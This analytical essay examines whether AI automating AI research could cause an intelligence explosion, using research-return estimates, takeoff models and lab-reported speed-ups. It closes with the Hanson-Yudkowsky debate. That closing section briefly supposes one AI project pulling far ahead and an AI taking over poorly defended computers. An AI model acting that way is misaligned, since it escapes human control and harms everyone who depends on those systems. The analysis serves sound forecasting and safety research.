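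The ratio also settles part of the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the kind of figures Hanson had asked for. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort behind each doubling of chip density rose about eighteenfold, or nearly 7% a year. Hanson was right that more researchers had not shortened the doubling time. But chip density grew by about 35% a year, roughly five times as fast as the effort. With no duplicated effort ($\lambda = 1$), that makes $\beta$ about 0.2 and the exponent $r$ about 1.8. Yudkowsky's series would then add up to a little under five years instead of four.

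So the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas does not by itself refute the 1998 illustration. A more serious weakness is that better chips also require new factories, which thinking alone cannot build. Software research requires much less construction, so most work since then has focused on it.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, collected data on several kinds of software. For the chess program Stockfish, they converted gains in playing strength into equivalent gains in computing speed, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling of speed. They measured research effort by the number of test games that volunteers' computers completed each day. The last column below converts their ratios into the exponent $r$, assuming no duplicated effort.

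| Field | Ratio $\lambda/\beta$ | Exponent $r$ if $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| US economy-wide productivity | about 0.25 to 0.32 | −2 to −1.1 |
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | about 0.83 | 0.8 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | 0.46 to 3.67 | −0.2 to 1.7 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 | −2 to 1.7 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | 1.28 to 6.90 | 1.2 to 1.9 |

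For the US economy, the lower figure is Erdil and colleagues' best fit and the higher one is Bloom and colleagues' estimate. The ranges for the last four fields are 90% intervals, and most include both values at which progress would speed up and values at which it would fizzle out. Software looks more promising than the economy as a whole, where the ratio is far below 1, but of the two fields closest to modern AI, vision and reinforcement learning, one falls above 1 and the other below.

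Even these wide ranges depend on having measured the right thing. The American data cover 67 years, but productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that Erdil and colleagues found the data only about as useful for telling $\lambda$ from $\beta$ as three independent observations. They could not even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The chess data were better in this respect, but the input in that study was computer tests, so its 0.83 is closer to a measure of the effect of more experiments than of more thinking.

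Not knowing $\lambda$ also makes the speed uncertain, because the ratio determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly. Suppose the ratio is 1.2 and the first doubling takes one month. With no duplication, the exponent is about 1.17 and the equation reaches infinity in nine months. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the exponent is about 1.08 and reaching infinity takes nearly 18 months.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, applied the same kind of ratio to AI software and thought the feedback could well be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. They use "software intelligence explosion" to mean progress that keeps accelerating with hardware and the number of human researchers held fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a gap of 0.39 between $\lambda$ and $\beta$, which makes the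 exponent 1.39. Software's growth rate would then rise tenfold after about 8.5 doublings of software, a 360-fold gain.

These figures all describe research that AI does entirely by itself. People still do part of the work today, so the figures are compatible with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that the current software loop has a little under 60% of the strength it needs.

### How far a run might go

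In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated what happens after AI takes over all research on AI software. They varied three unknowns together: the initial speed-up from full automation, the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, and how much software could improve before reaching its limits. Their central value for $\lambda/\beta$ was about 1.2, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

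They estimated a chance of about 60% that such a run would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and a chance of about 20% that it would compress more than ten. At the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, three years of progress increases effective compute 2,000- to 3,000-fold. That is somewhat less than the 10,000-fold increase that Davidson once estimated would separate AI able to do a fifth of cognitive work from AI able to do all of it.

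Davidson and Houlden describe these chances as guesses, which is reasonable given how uncertain the inputs are. In the middle of their range, a laboratory moves several years ahead in a period of some months, which falls between Vinge's hundred hours and a transition lasting decades. That is too fast for new power stations to be built and probably too fast for legislation to be passed.

### Fast growth without an asymptote

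In the standard equation, any growth that outpaces every exponential also reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this follows from having chosen a power of $A$, and that it isn't true in general. His simplest counterexample is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log A, \qquad \text{with the solution} \qquad A(t) = A_0^{\,e^{t}}.$$

The growth rate here is $\log A$, so it rises by the same amount with every doubling. Successive doublings take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on times as long as the first. The sum of these times has no limit, whereas 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2. $A$ therefore eventually grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date.

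An AI workforce might follow this equation if researchers learned from one another, so that each one's productivity grew in proportion to the logarithm of their population. Ray Kurzweil favoured this form in 2003 for much the same reason. The case is narrow, and Ord admits that the equation would no longer apply if researchers duplicated even a little of each other's work.

His second argument has wider application. A differential equation treats every improvement as feeding back immediately, but a real AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can help. Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time. If generation $n$ takes time $T_n$ and adds $\Delta A_n$ to ability, there is an asymptote only when

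$$\sum T_n \text{ is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite.}$$

The first condition requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time, so generation times must shrink quickly towards zero. A sequence such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 shrinks too slowly, but 1, 1/4, 1/9 shrinks fast enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same threshold when he studied computers that design faster computers. The second condition is much easier to meet, since even a fixed gain per generation is enough.

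If the generation time is constant, $A$ cannot reach infinity in finite time, however large the gains. For example, if $r = 2$, $A$ starts at 1 and each generation adds $A^2$, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The differential equation for the same case reaches infinity after one generation time. If a generation takes three months, the stepwise version takes 15 months to reach 3.3 million.

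Suppose the same correction is applied to Yudkowsky's 1998 series, so that no doubling takes less than three months. After four years, when the computers in the original series become infinitely fast, the computers in the corrected series are 32 times as fast as at the start. They are 512 times as fast after five years and about half a billion times as fast after ten. Their speed grows steadily at sixteenfold a year, which is still far faster than any industry has ever grown.

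Ord broadly expects growth to start out exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI shortens the generations. Once they can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential before levelling off near some ceiling. That ceiling might be the best possible algorithm for the available chips or a lack of suitable training data, so an explosion could stop well short of perfect reasoning. He also warns that the lack of a vertical asymptote shouldn't be reassuring. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

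Ord's analysis also implies limits on what a laboratory could learn from its own data. Suppose ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. An observer using the standard equation would conclude that an asymptote lay ahead. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would never reach an asymptote, although it would be about 310 times higher by the end of the first year. Whether an asymptote exists depends on the whole future course of the loop. A measured $r$ above 1 is therefore only some evidence for an explosion, and that evidence is weaker when the measurements are noisy and the value is close to 1, as most current estimates are.

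Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. Chess ratings have risen in roughly a straight line, but a rating is the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so the same record looks exponential when plotted as odds. Some scales can even reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. The evaluation group METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take people. A system that never failed at such tasks would have an infinite score, but it might still be poor at kinds of work that METR doesn't test.

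### What keeps the generations long

Training is the most obvious delay. In early 2025 a leading AI took about three months to train, and companies released their main new models one to two years apart. Three months is more than twenty times as long as Vinge's entire hard takeoff.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, starts from a loop in which software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. That corresponds to an $r$ of 1.2, though Davidson thought the number of doublings could be as low as two or higher than ten. To double the overall pace, a laboratory must also halve the training time, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model faster instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after every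 six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

This assumes that laboratories have been shortening their training runs all along. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over the research while a run still lasts 100 days and progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. Half the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to continual retraining. The delay is then much larger:

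| Doublings before the pace doubles | Equivalent $r$ | Months to infinity without retraining | With retraining, from 100-day runs | With retraining, from 30-day runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.23 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Davidson concluded that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs have become much shorter by the time it starts or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. This model still reaches infinity because its training runs can keep getting shorter without limit. If training on a given set of chips can't take less than, say, two weeks, growth would follow Ord's steady exponential towards the end.

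The main way around this delay is to improve a model without retraining it. Developers can give it better instructions or tools, or make it cheaper to run, and some of these changes take seconds to try. Ord doubts that they would go far alone. An AI that keeps rewriting the program around an unchanged model will probably run out of useful changes soon. At the other extreme, developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The quickest loops therefore seem to have the least room for improvement, and a takeoff in days would have to get nearly all its gains from them or from a single discovery.

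Testing also adds to the generation time. An algorithm that helps a small model may not help a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to train a large one. Scarce compute and tasks that only people can do would lengthen the generation time further. A developer may also want to check that a new AI is safe before letting it design the next. The developer controls this delay, unlike most delays in the economy, and competition gives it a reason to cut the checks short. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times, and he lists compulsory pauses at set levels of ability among the possible restrictions.

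Training data may be the hardest delay to overcome. Developers now draw on human work to improve their data, by paying experts to demonstrate tasks and having AI reproduce software that people wrote. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that human work won't be enough above human level, where AI would have to make better data than any that exists. It predicts that this would slow the explosion but not prevent it, because trial and error with automatic scoring already produces data of superhuman quality in some fields. Tom Reed, a sceptic quoted in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, objects that AI needs such data to master the research process in the first place.

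Both sides therefore expect data to slow the loop, but they disagree about how much. Automatic scoring works well for programs that tests can check, but badly for choosing which research idea should get the next three months of a data centre's time, because the score arrives only after those three months.

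## What limits AI research done by AI

A laboratory that improves its AI through software alone needs no new factories, customers or permits to do so. It still needs chips to test ideas on and, so far, people to do the research that AI can't. If either runs short, the laboratory could face the same kind of restraint that More expected in the wider economy.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

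Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI laboratories can substitute thinking for computing power. Good researchers can design better experiments, run them at small scale and skip the unpromising ones, so more thought may save compute. But they eventually have to test their ideas on a large model.

Their model adds compute for experiments to Jones's research equation:

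$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,A^{1-\beta}\,F(K, L)^{\lambda}.$$

$A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $\theta$ sets the overall pace. As before, $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated effort and $\beta$ for ideas getting harder to find. $F$ combines research compute $K$ with labour $L$, at a constant elasticity of substitution. Now hold the chips fixed and let AI do any researcher's job, so that better software supplies more labour. The elasticity then determines what it takes for progress to keep accelerating:

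| Elasticity between compute and labour | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | $\lambda > \beta$ |
| Exactly 1 | $(1-\gamma)\lambda > \beta$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of compute |
| Below 1 | $\beta < 0$ |

The top row gives the usual condition, which ignores experiments. The middle condition is much harder to meet. Compute makes up roughly two thirds of research spending, so $\lambda$ would have to be more than three times $\beta$, whereas Davidson and Houlden's central value for $\lambda/\beta$ was about 1.2. The last condition requires ideas to get easier to find as researchers use them up. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

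To estimate the elasticity, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. A company that wants to keep its costs down uses more of whatever gets cheaper, and the size of the shift reveals the elasticity $\sigma$:

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant},$$

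where $H$ is the number of employees, $w$ their pay and $p$ the price of compute. The result was 2.58. When compute got 1% cheaper relative to pay, companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee, so the two look like good substitutes.

The other version of the model counts experiments at the scale of the leading AI systems instead of raw compute. A laboratory that trains bigger models needs bigger tests, so it can run fewer of them on the same chips. In this version, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make frontier-scale experiments indispensable.

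The same history can produce both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, and a laboratory responds by using a hundred times as much of it per employee, which looks like an elasticity of 2. If the largest training run has also grown a hundredfold, the laboratory runs the same number of frontier-scale experiments per employee as before. Each experiment has become ten times more expensive relative to pay, yet the number per employee has not fallen, so the elasticity is zero.

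To see what the estimates would mean for a laboratory with a thousand times as much thinking and no extra compute, put them into the two-input formula with equal weights:

| Version | Elasticity | Research output | Limit with infinite thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.58 | about 330 times | none |
| Raw compute, with prices calculated differently | 0.89 | about 16 times | about 325 times |
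| Frontier-scale experiments | −0.10 (taken as zero) | no change | no change |

The 0.89 in the middle row comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's own checks. They call the results of all their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the value that separates their conditions. At 0.89 the acceleration would eventually stop, though a laboratory that did sixteen times as much research on the same chips would have avoided most of the shortage for a while.

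The least reliable figure in Whitfill and Wu's data is research compute. They had one press report, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that every company could run the same number of frontier-scale experiments each year, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. An error in the ratio would matter only if the true ratio changed, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

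Whitfill and Wu also point out that if the first version were right, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the first estimate, but it did. This is some evidence for the second version, but not strong evidence, because their figure for training compute is always exactly three times the research compute they are trying to explain.

In the second version, smaller experiments could ease the shortage without more chips. If researchers can learn what they need from an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier training run, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu hold the size of experiments relative to frontier runs constant, but an AI with better judgement than any human researcher might be able to use smaller tests. The obstacle is that much of the past progress in algorithms, as Gundlach and others found, has helped mainly at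 large scale, where small tests are least informative.

Laboratories treat compute as scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted its new Astra model to high-security research environments on 7 August, after signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the chips allocated to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved other models onto those chips, making up about 85% of the drop. Evidently many experiments were waiting for chips, though the figures don't show how much the wait had slowed progress.

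### The tasks left to people

In Jones's equation, enough mediocre researchers can always replace an excellent one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI points out that this implies some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli builds a model without this assumption.

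The model divides research into many tasks. Capability, $\alpha$, is the share of them that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks. Doing an automated task better counts as efficiency. The number of human researchers $L$ and the stock of chips are fixed. Let $X$ be the amount of AI labour those chips supply, measured in human researchers. Provided AI labour is plentiful enough that people are better employed on the tasks only they can do, research output is

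$$R = \left[\alpha\left(\frac{X}{\alpha}\right)^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

If AI labour is scarcer than that, some people go back to tasks AI could do, and output is simply $L + X$. The elasticity $\sigma$ here is between one research task and another, and it is below 1, which makes $\rho$ negative. As $X$ grows without limit, the first term vanishes and leaves a ceiling:

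$$R_{\max} = L\,(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}.$$

Tadepalli's central value for the elasticity is 0.61, which gives an exponent of about 2.56. Automating half of the tasks can raise research output to about 6 times the human-only level, and automating 90% to about 370 times. These gains are large because everyone whose task AI takes over moves to the remaining tasks, as in the more generous column of the earlier table on weak links.

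The ceiling is only a limit, though. How close a laboratory gets to it depends on how much AI labour it has. The table gives research output as a multiple of what people would produce alone:

| Tasks automated | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | about 134,000 |

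To raise research output substantially, a laboratory has to increase both its AI labour and the share of tasks it automates. With half of the tasks automated, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises output only from 4.3 to 5.8, because people still do the other half. With AI labour at ten times human labour, going from 90% to 99% automation does not raise output, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks.

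To turn this into a condition for acceleration, Tadepalli supposes that each 1% improvement in technology raises efficiency by $\eta$% and shrinks the share of tasks left to people by $\mu$%. Progress then keeps accelerating only if

$$\frac{\lambda\,\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\lambda\,\mu}{(1-\sigma)\,\beta} > 1.$$

The left-hand ratio is the return to research in efficiency, and the right-hand ratio is the return in capability. The share left to people never reaches zero in this model, but progress can still run away if that share shrinks fast enough.

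**Measuring efficiency.** As in the earlier estimates, the efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year in natural logarithms (about 2.5-fold) and research effort growth at 0.86 (about 2.4-fold, based on staff numbers). The return is therefore 1.07, so each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough to produce the next doubling.

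The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. The falling cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions gives 1.17. A study of training language models gives 0.99, and one of training image recognition models gives 0.92. The fourth estimate counts only improvements that work at any scale and gives 0.09. Using only the first estimate would give a return of 1.36, and using only the fourth would give 0.10. If the fourth is the relevant one, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could not have a runaway.

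**Measuring capability.** Nobody has a full list of which AI research tasks have been automated, so Tadepalli estimates the capability return from the length of tasks AI can complete. In METR's tests, the task length at which AI succeeds half the time has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more training compute. Tadepalli also assumes that the share of research time spent on tasks above a given length falls by 60% whenever that length doubles. The resulting capability return is 3.45, well above 1.

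The 60% comes from only 15 test tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, the best AI of April 2026 could already manage tasks of about 17 hours, so the data barely cover the longer tasks still left to people. Taken literally, the same curve implies that this AI could do almost 90% of the work, but in August 2026 Anthropic rated no part of the work of building AI as fully automated. Tadepalli's calculation needs only the rate of change, not the level, but the mismatch is still a reason to distrust the comfortable margin.

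To allow for such doubts, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates:

| Return to research | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the odds of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are noisy and come from different periods. The finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations is more robust. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

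The model leaves out experiments. Its chips only run AI researchers, so the shortage that Whitfill and Wu looked for can't arise. The two ceilings can apply at once. If AI did 90% of the tasks and research labour grew 370-fold, but labour and experiments had equal weight and an elasticity of 0.5, research output would only double. The efficiency return also falls from 1.07 to 0.8 if the growth of experiment compute is added to the growth of research effort, as Tadepalli does at the upper end of one range.

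Other omissions might make the model too pessimistic. In the model, an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at choosing. The model also doesn't cover a laboratory that has completely automated research, which some forecasters expect within a few years. Human work would then no longer limit progress, and the remaining limits would be chips, data and the difficulty of the remaining ideas.

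### How much each better model helps with the next

Cunningham and colleagues take a route that doesn't require a list of tasks. Their threshold, that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research productivity by at least 15%, comes from multiplying three links of the loop. Software progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1:

$$\underbrace{\text{return to research}}_{\approx\,1} \times \underbrace{\text{research gain per point}}_{x} \times \underbrace{\text{points per unit of efficiency}}_{\approx\,6.5} > 1.$$

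The return to research is set at 1 because the quality of algorithms and the inputs to research have both grown about threefold a year. The 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. On that scale, doubling the quality of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must double the amount of research done, so each point must increase it by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5).

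Anthropic's fourfold speed-up over 16 points works out to 9% a point, below the threshold of 15%. Meeting the threshold would have required research to become about twelve times as productive over the same 16 points.

Even the 9% probably overstates the strength of the loop, because it describes how much faster engineers felt they worked, and their time is only one input to research. If people's work accounts for a third of the cost and compute for the rest, a 9% gain in their productivity adds about 3% to research effort. However, the gain per point seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could barely write a program. An average over the past two years could therefore miss a loop that is about to cross the threshold.

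A METR experiment offers some direct evidence on whether a laboratory can buy more research by running more AI. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train quickly. The agents found the easy improvements cheaply, but in one run they had more or less stopped finding new ones after spending a few thousand dollars. People cost more at first, at roughly \$2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but kept finding improvements for longer. This suggests that running thousands of copies of today's AI on the same problem would bring steeply diminishing returns. A better AI would be able to find further improvements, so the limit applies to each generation of AI rather than to the whole process of AI improving AI.

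### When only some abilities improve

AI might speed up one part of its own development but not another. Suppose training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, training would still need half as much as before, and progress would then return to the rate at which the other process improves. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They think spurts are likely, because AI is much better at work that a computer can check quickly. For example, it can make a program run faster and measure the result in seconds, but testing a new design for the whole model requires training one.

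Some improvements also have low ceilings. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, the best programmer in the world can at most double its speed.

The same paper separates narrow ability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad ability, which matters to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only narrow ability, so a laboratory could end up with AI that is superb at making AI score well on tests but improves only gradually at running a business or treating patients. In the paper's equations, broad ability accelerates only if the loop is strong enough to offset any weakening of the link between better algorithms and broad ability. Suppose each 1% improvement in algorithms raises the yearly gain by 1.2%, so that algorithms accelerate. If the same 1% weakens the link by 0.3%, the total for broad ability is 0.9, and its growth slows while algorithms keep accelerating.

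In a narrow acceleration of this kind, AI might far surpass people at mathematics, programming and some kinds of chemistry, but remain weakly superhuman or worse at every task whose results are hard to check. Hacking would still be a concern, because its results are easy to check. The narrow phase could also end abruptly if the system found an algorithm that learned broad skills quickly.

### What laboratories say about their own research

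Since mid-2026 the leading laboratories have published figures, mostly measures of activity, on how much of this work AI already does. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation, whereas before June they had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher was using more than \$600 of AI a day at list prices. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing over a growing share of AI development to AI, though not yet to the point where an AI designs its own successor alone.

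The amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If programming takes up a third of a researcher's time, doing it instantly would make the researcher only 1.5 times as fast. Some of the code that AI adds may also not be useful. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this implied for researchers' speed. A reader of his essay pointed out that if half of the job is something other than coding, and the two halves must go together in fixed proportions, even instant coding can at most double the amount of useful code. Eight times as much code means that the proportions are flexible or that engineers are writing a lot of code they would once have considered not worth the trouble, and probably both.

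Anthropic also has a more careful measure. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Favaro and Wright (2026) divided the company's work on its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude did, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude took a general request and did most of the job, and a person approved the result. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work but, as Globaia notes, fully automated none of it.

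Claude also did the rating. Its ratings matched those of staff exactly in 59% of cases and came within one level in 97%. Two members of staff rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so human ratings would apparently have been no more consistent. Another company might still draw up the list of tasks differently and get a different percentage.

Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the 26% could raise research output. If the work Claude led were fully automated, which is a generous assumption, and the people it freed all moved to the rest, output could rise to at most 1.35 times the human-only level at an elasticity of zero, or 2.2 times at 0.61. These limits cover only the work Claude led, and people also had help with most of the remainder, so the true gain might be larger. Still, the rise from under 1% to 26% is far from a 26-fold increase in speed.

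The work that AI has not yet automated is also more important than its share of the total suggests. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents wrote in August, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company expects overall progress to lag behind its activity figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' effort. It also expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Its researchers each ran more experiments than ever before, but they also had more chips, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from AI and how much from the added compute.

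### From busier researchers to faster progress

How much faster research goes when its researchers speed up depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and everything else research needs. Anthropic had observed a fourfold speed-up among its researchers, and in the spring of 2026 it estimated that progress would double only at about ten times that, or roughly fortyfold. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a speed-up of about five would probably be enough. In the two-input formula with equal weights, forty corresponds to an elasticity of roughly 0.5 and five to roughly 0.74. Both values are well within the range of published estimates, but the speed-up they require differs eightfold, which affects how soon AI could double the pace of its own development.

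The best evidence on the pace itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff examined internal data and test scores for unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's models gained about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 a year after that, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

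Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 if other laboratories' models are included. The 1.4 figure could be more accurate if Anthropic was only catching up with its competitors in late 2025.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up in October. If that is right, AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. A sevenfold or eightfold speed-up of researchers' work since the spring would be hard to believe, so this looks closer to Redwood's guess than to Anthropic's. But Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust.

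Progress has nearly doubled its pace before, when AI was doing very little AI research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the same index to April 2024, around the time that laboratories turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A good new method can therefore produce the same acceleration as a feedback loop, at least for a year or two.

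Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI a plausible cause, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up below two. METR calculated 1.97 for one of the main indicators from a private version of that report, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July. Cotra thinks the company has now crossed it.

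If AI has given Anthropic a one-time boost that doubled its pace of progress, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If each gain also speeds up the next, one group of forecasters expects four to five years' worth, with a chance of much more, according to Globaia. The data so far fit both possibilities. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following twelve months, although its staff had changed their minds about this several times during the investigation.

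None of this evidence comes from a laboratory whose hardware has stopped growing. Anthropic kept adding chips throughout the period, and METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. The tasks measured were also well defined, and a narrow acceleration would appear first in such tasks. The results are good evidence that AI can already speed up research at a laboratory with plenty of new chips, but much weaker evidence that progress could continue through software alone once the supply of new chips ran out.

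## Whether one discovery could produce a sudden jump

The whole industry gained from the turn to reasoning models in 2024, because rivals copied the method within months. Yudkowsky has long expected a more abrupt advance, in which one discovery carries a single project far past everyone else before money, chips or customers can slow it down. Hanson thought that very unlikely. They debated it on a blog in late 2008, and their posts became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

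### A few deep insights or thousands of small ones

Yudkowsky's argument for a jump runs roughly as follows:

1. A few deep insights separate a mediocre thinking machine from a powerful one.
2. The project that finds them first can use them before they spread.
3. An AI can put its gains straight back into its own thinking, which people have never been able to do.
4. One project could therefore go from unremarkable to dominant in a very short time.

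Hanson disputed the first three steps. He imagined a company called UberTool that improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had the right ideas years before almost anyone else, and a skilled team to carry them out. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools had not made his team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped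 Engelbart much. He argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

This is only one example, and Yudkowsky thought it lacked a crucial property he called recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. A mouse helps an engineer edit a document but leaves the engineer's mind as it was. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs would build on their own successes any more than human teams with good tools do.

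The history of AI since 2008 partly supports each of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) credits much of the progress after 2017 to the transformer, a neural network design that kept improving as developers added data and computing power. The transformer looks like a deep insight, but achieving that progress took years of engineering and enormous spending. Its inventors also published the design, so no single project used it to pull far ahead of the others.

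Hanson also listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between the winner of a technological race and everyone else. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when early wins bring more resources, and when the first to arrive can easily take something valuable. It narrows when rivals can copy one another, when they follow common standards or own shares in one another, and when they trade, because a winner that buys parts from other firms makes them richer too.

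The ancestor of all life on Earth seems to have eliminated all trace of any other form of life, while the pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller lead over their rivals. Hanson thought leads had shrunk mainly because information had become easier to copy. Yudkowsky agreed with every reason Hanson listed and added other factors. For instance, AI projects with different values have less reason to share discoveries than Engelbart had for sharing the mouse, and an AI that took over poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs. The two mostly agreed about which conditions would matter but disagreed about which would hold for AI.

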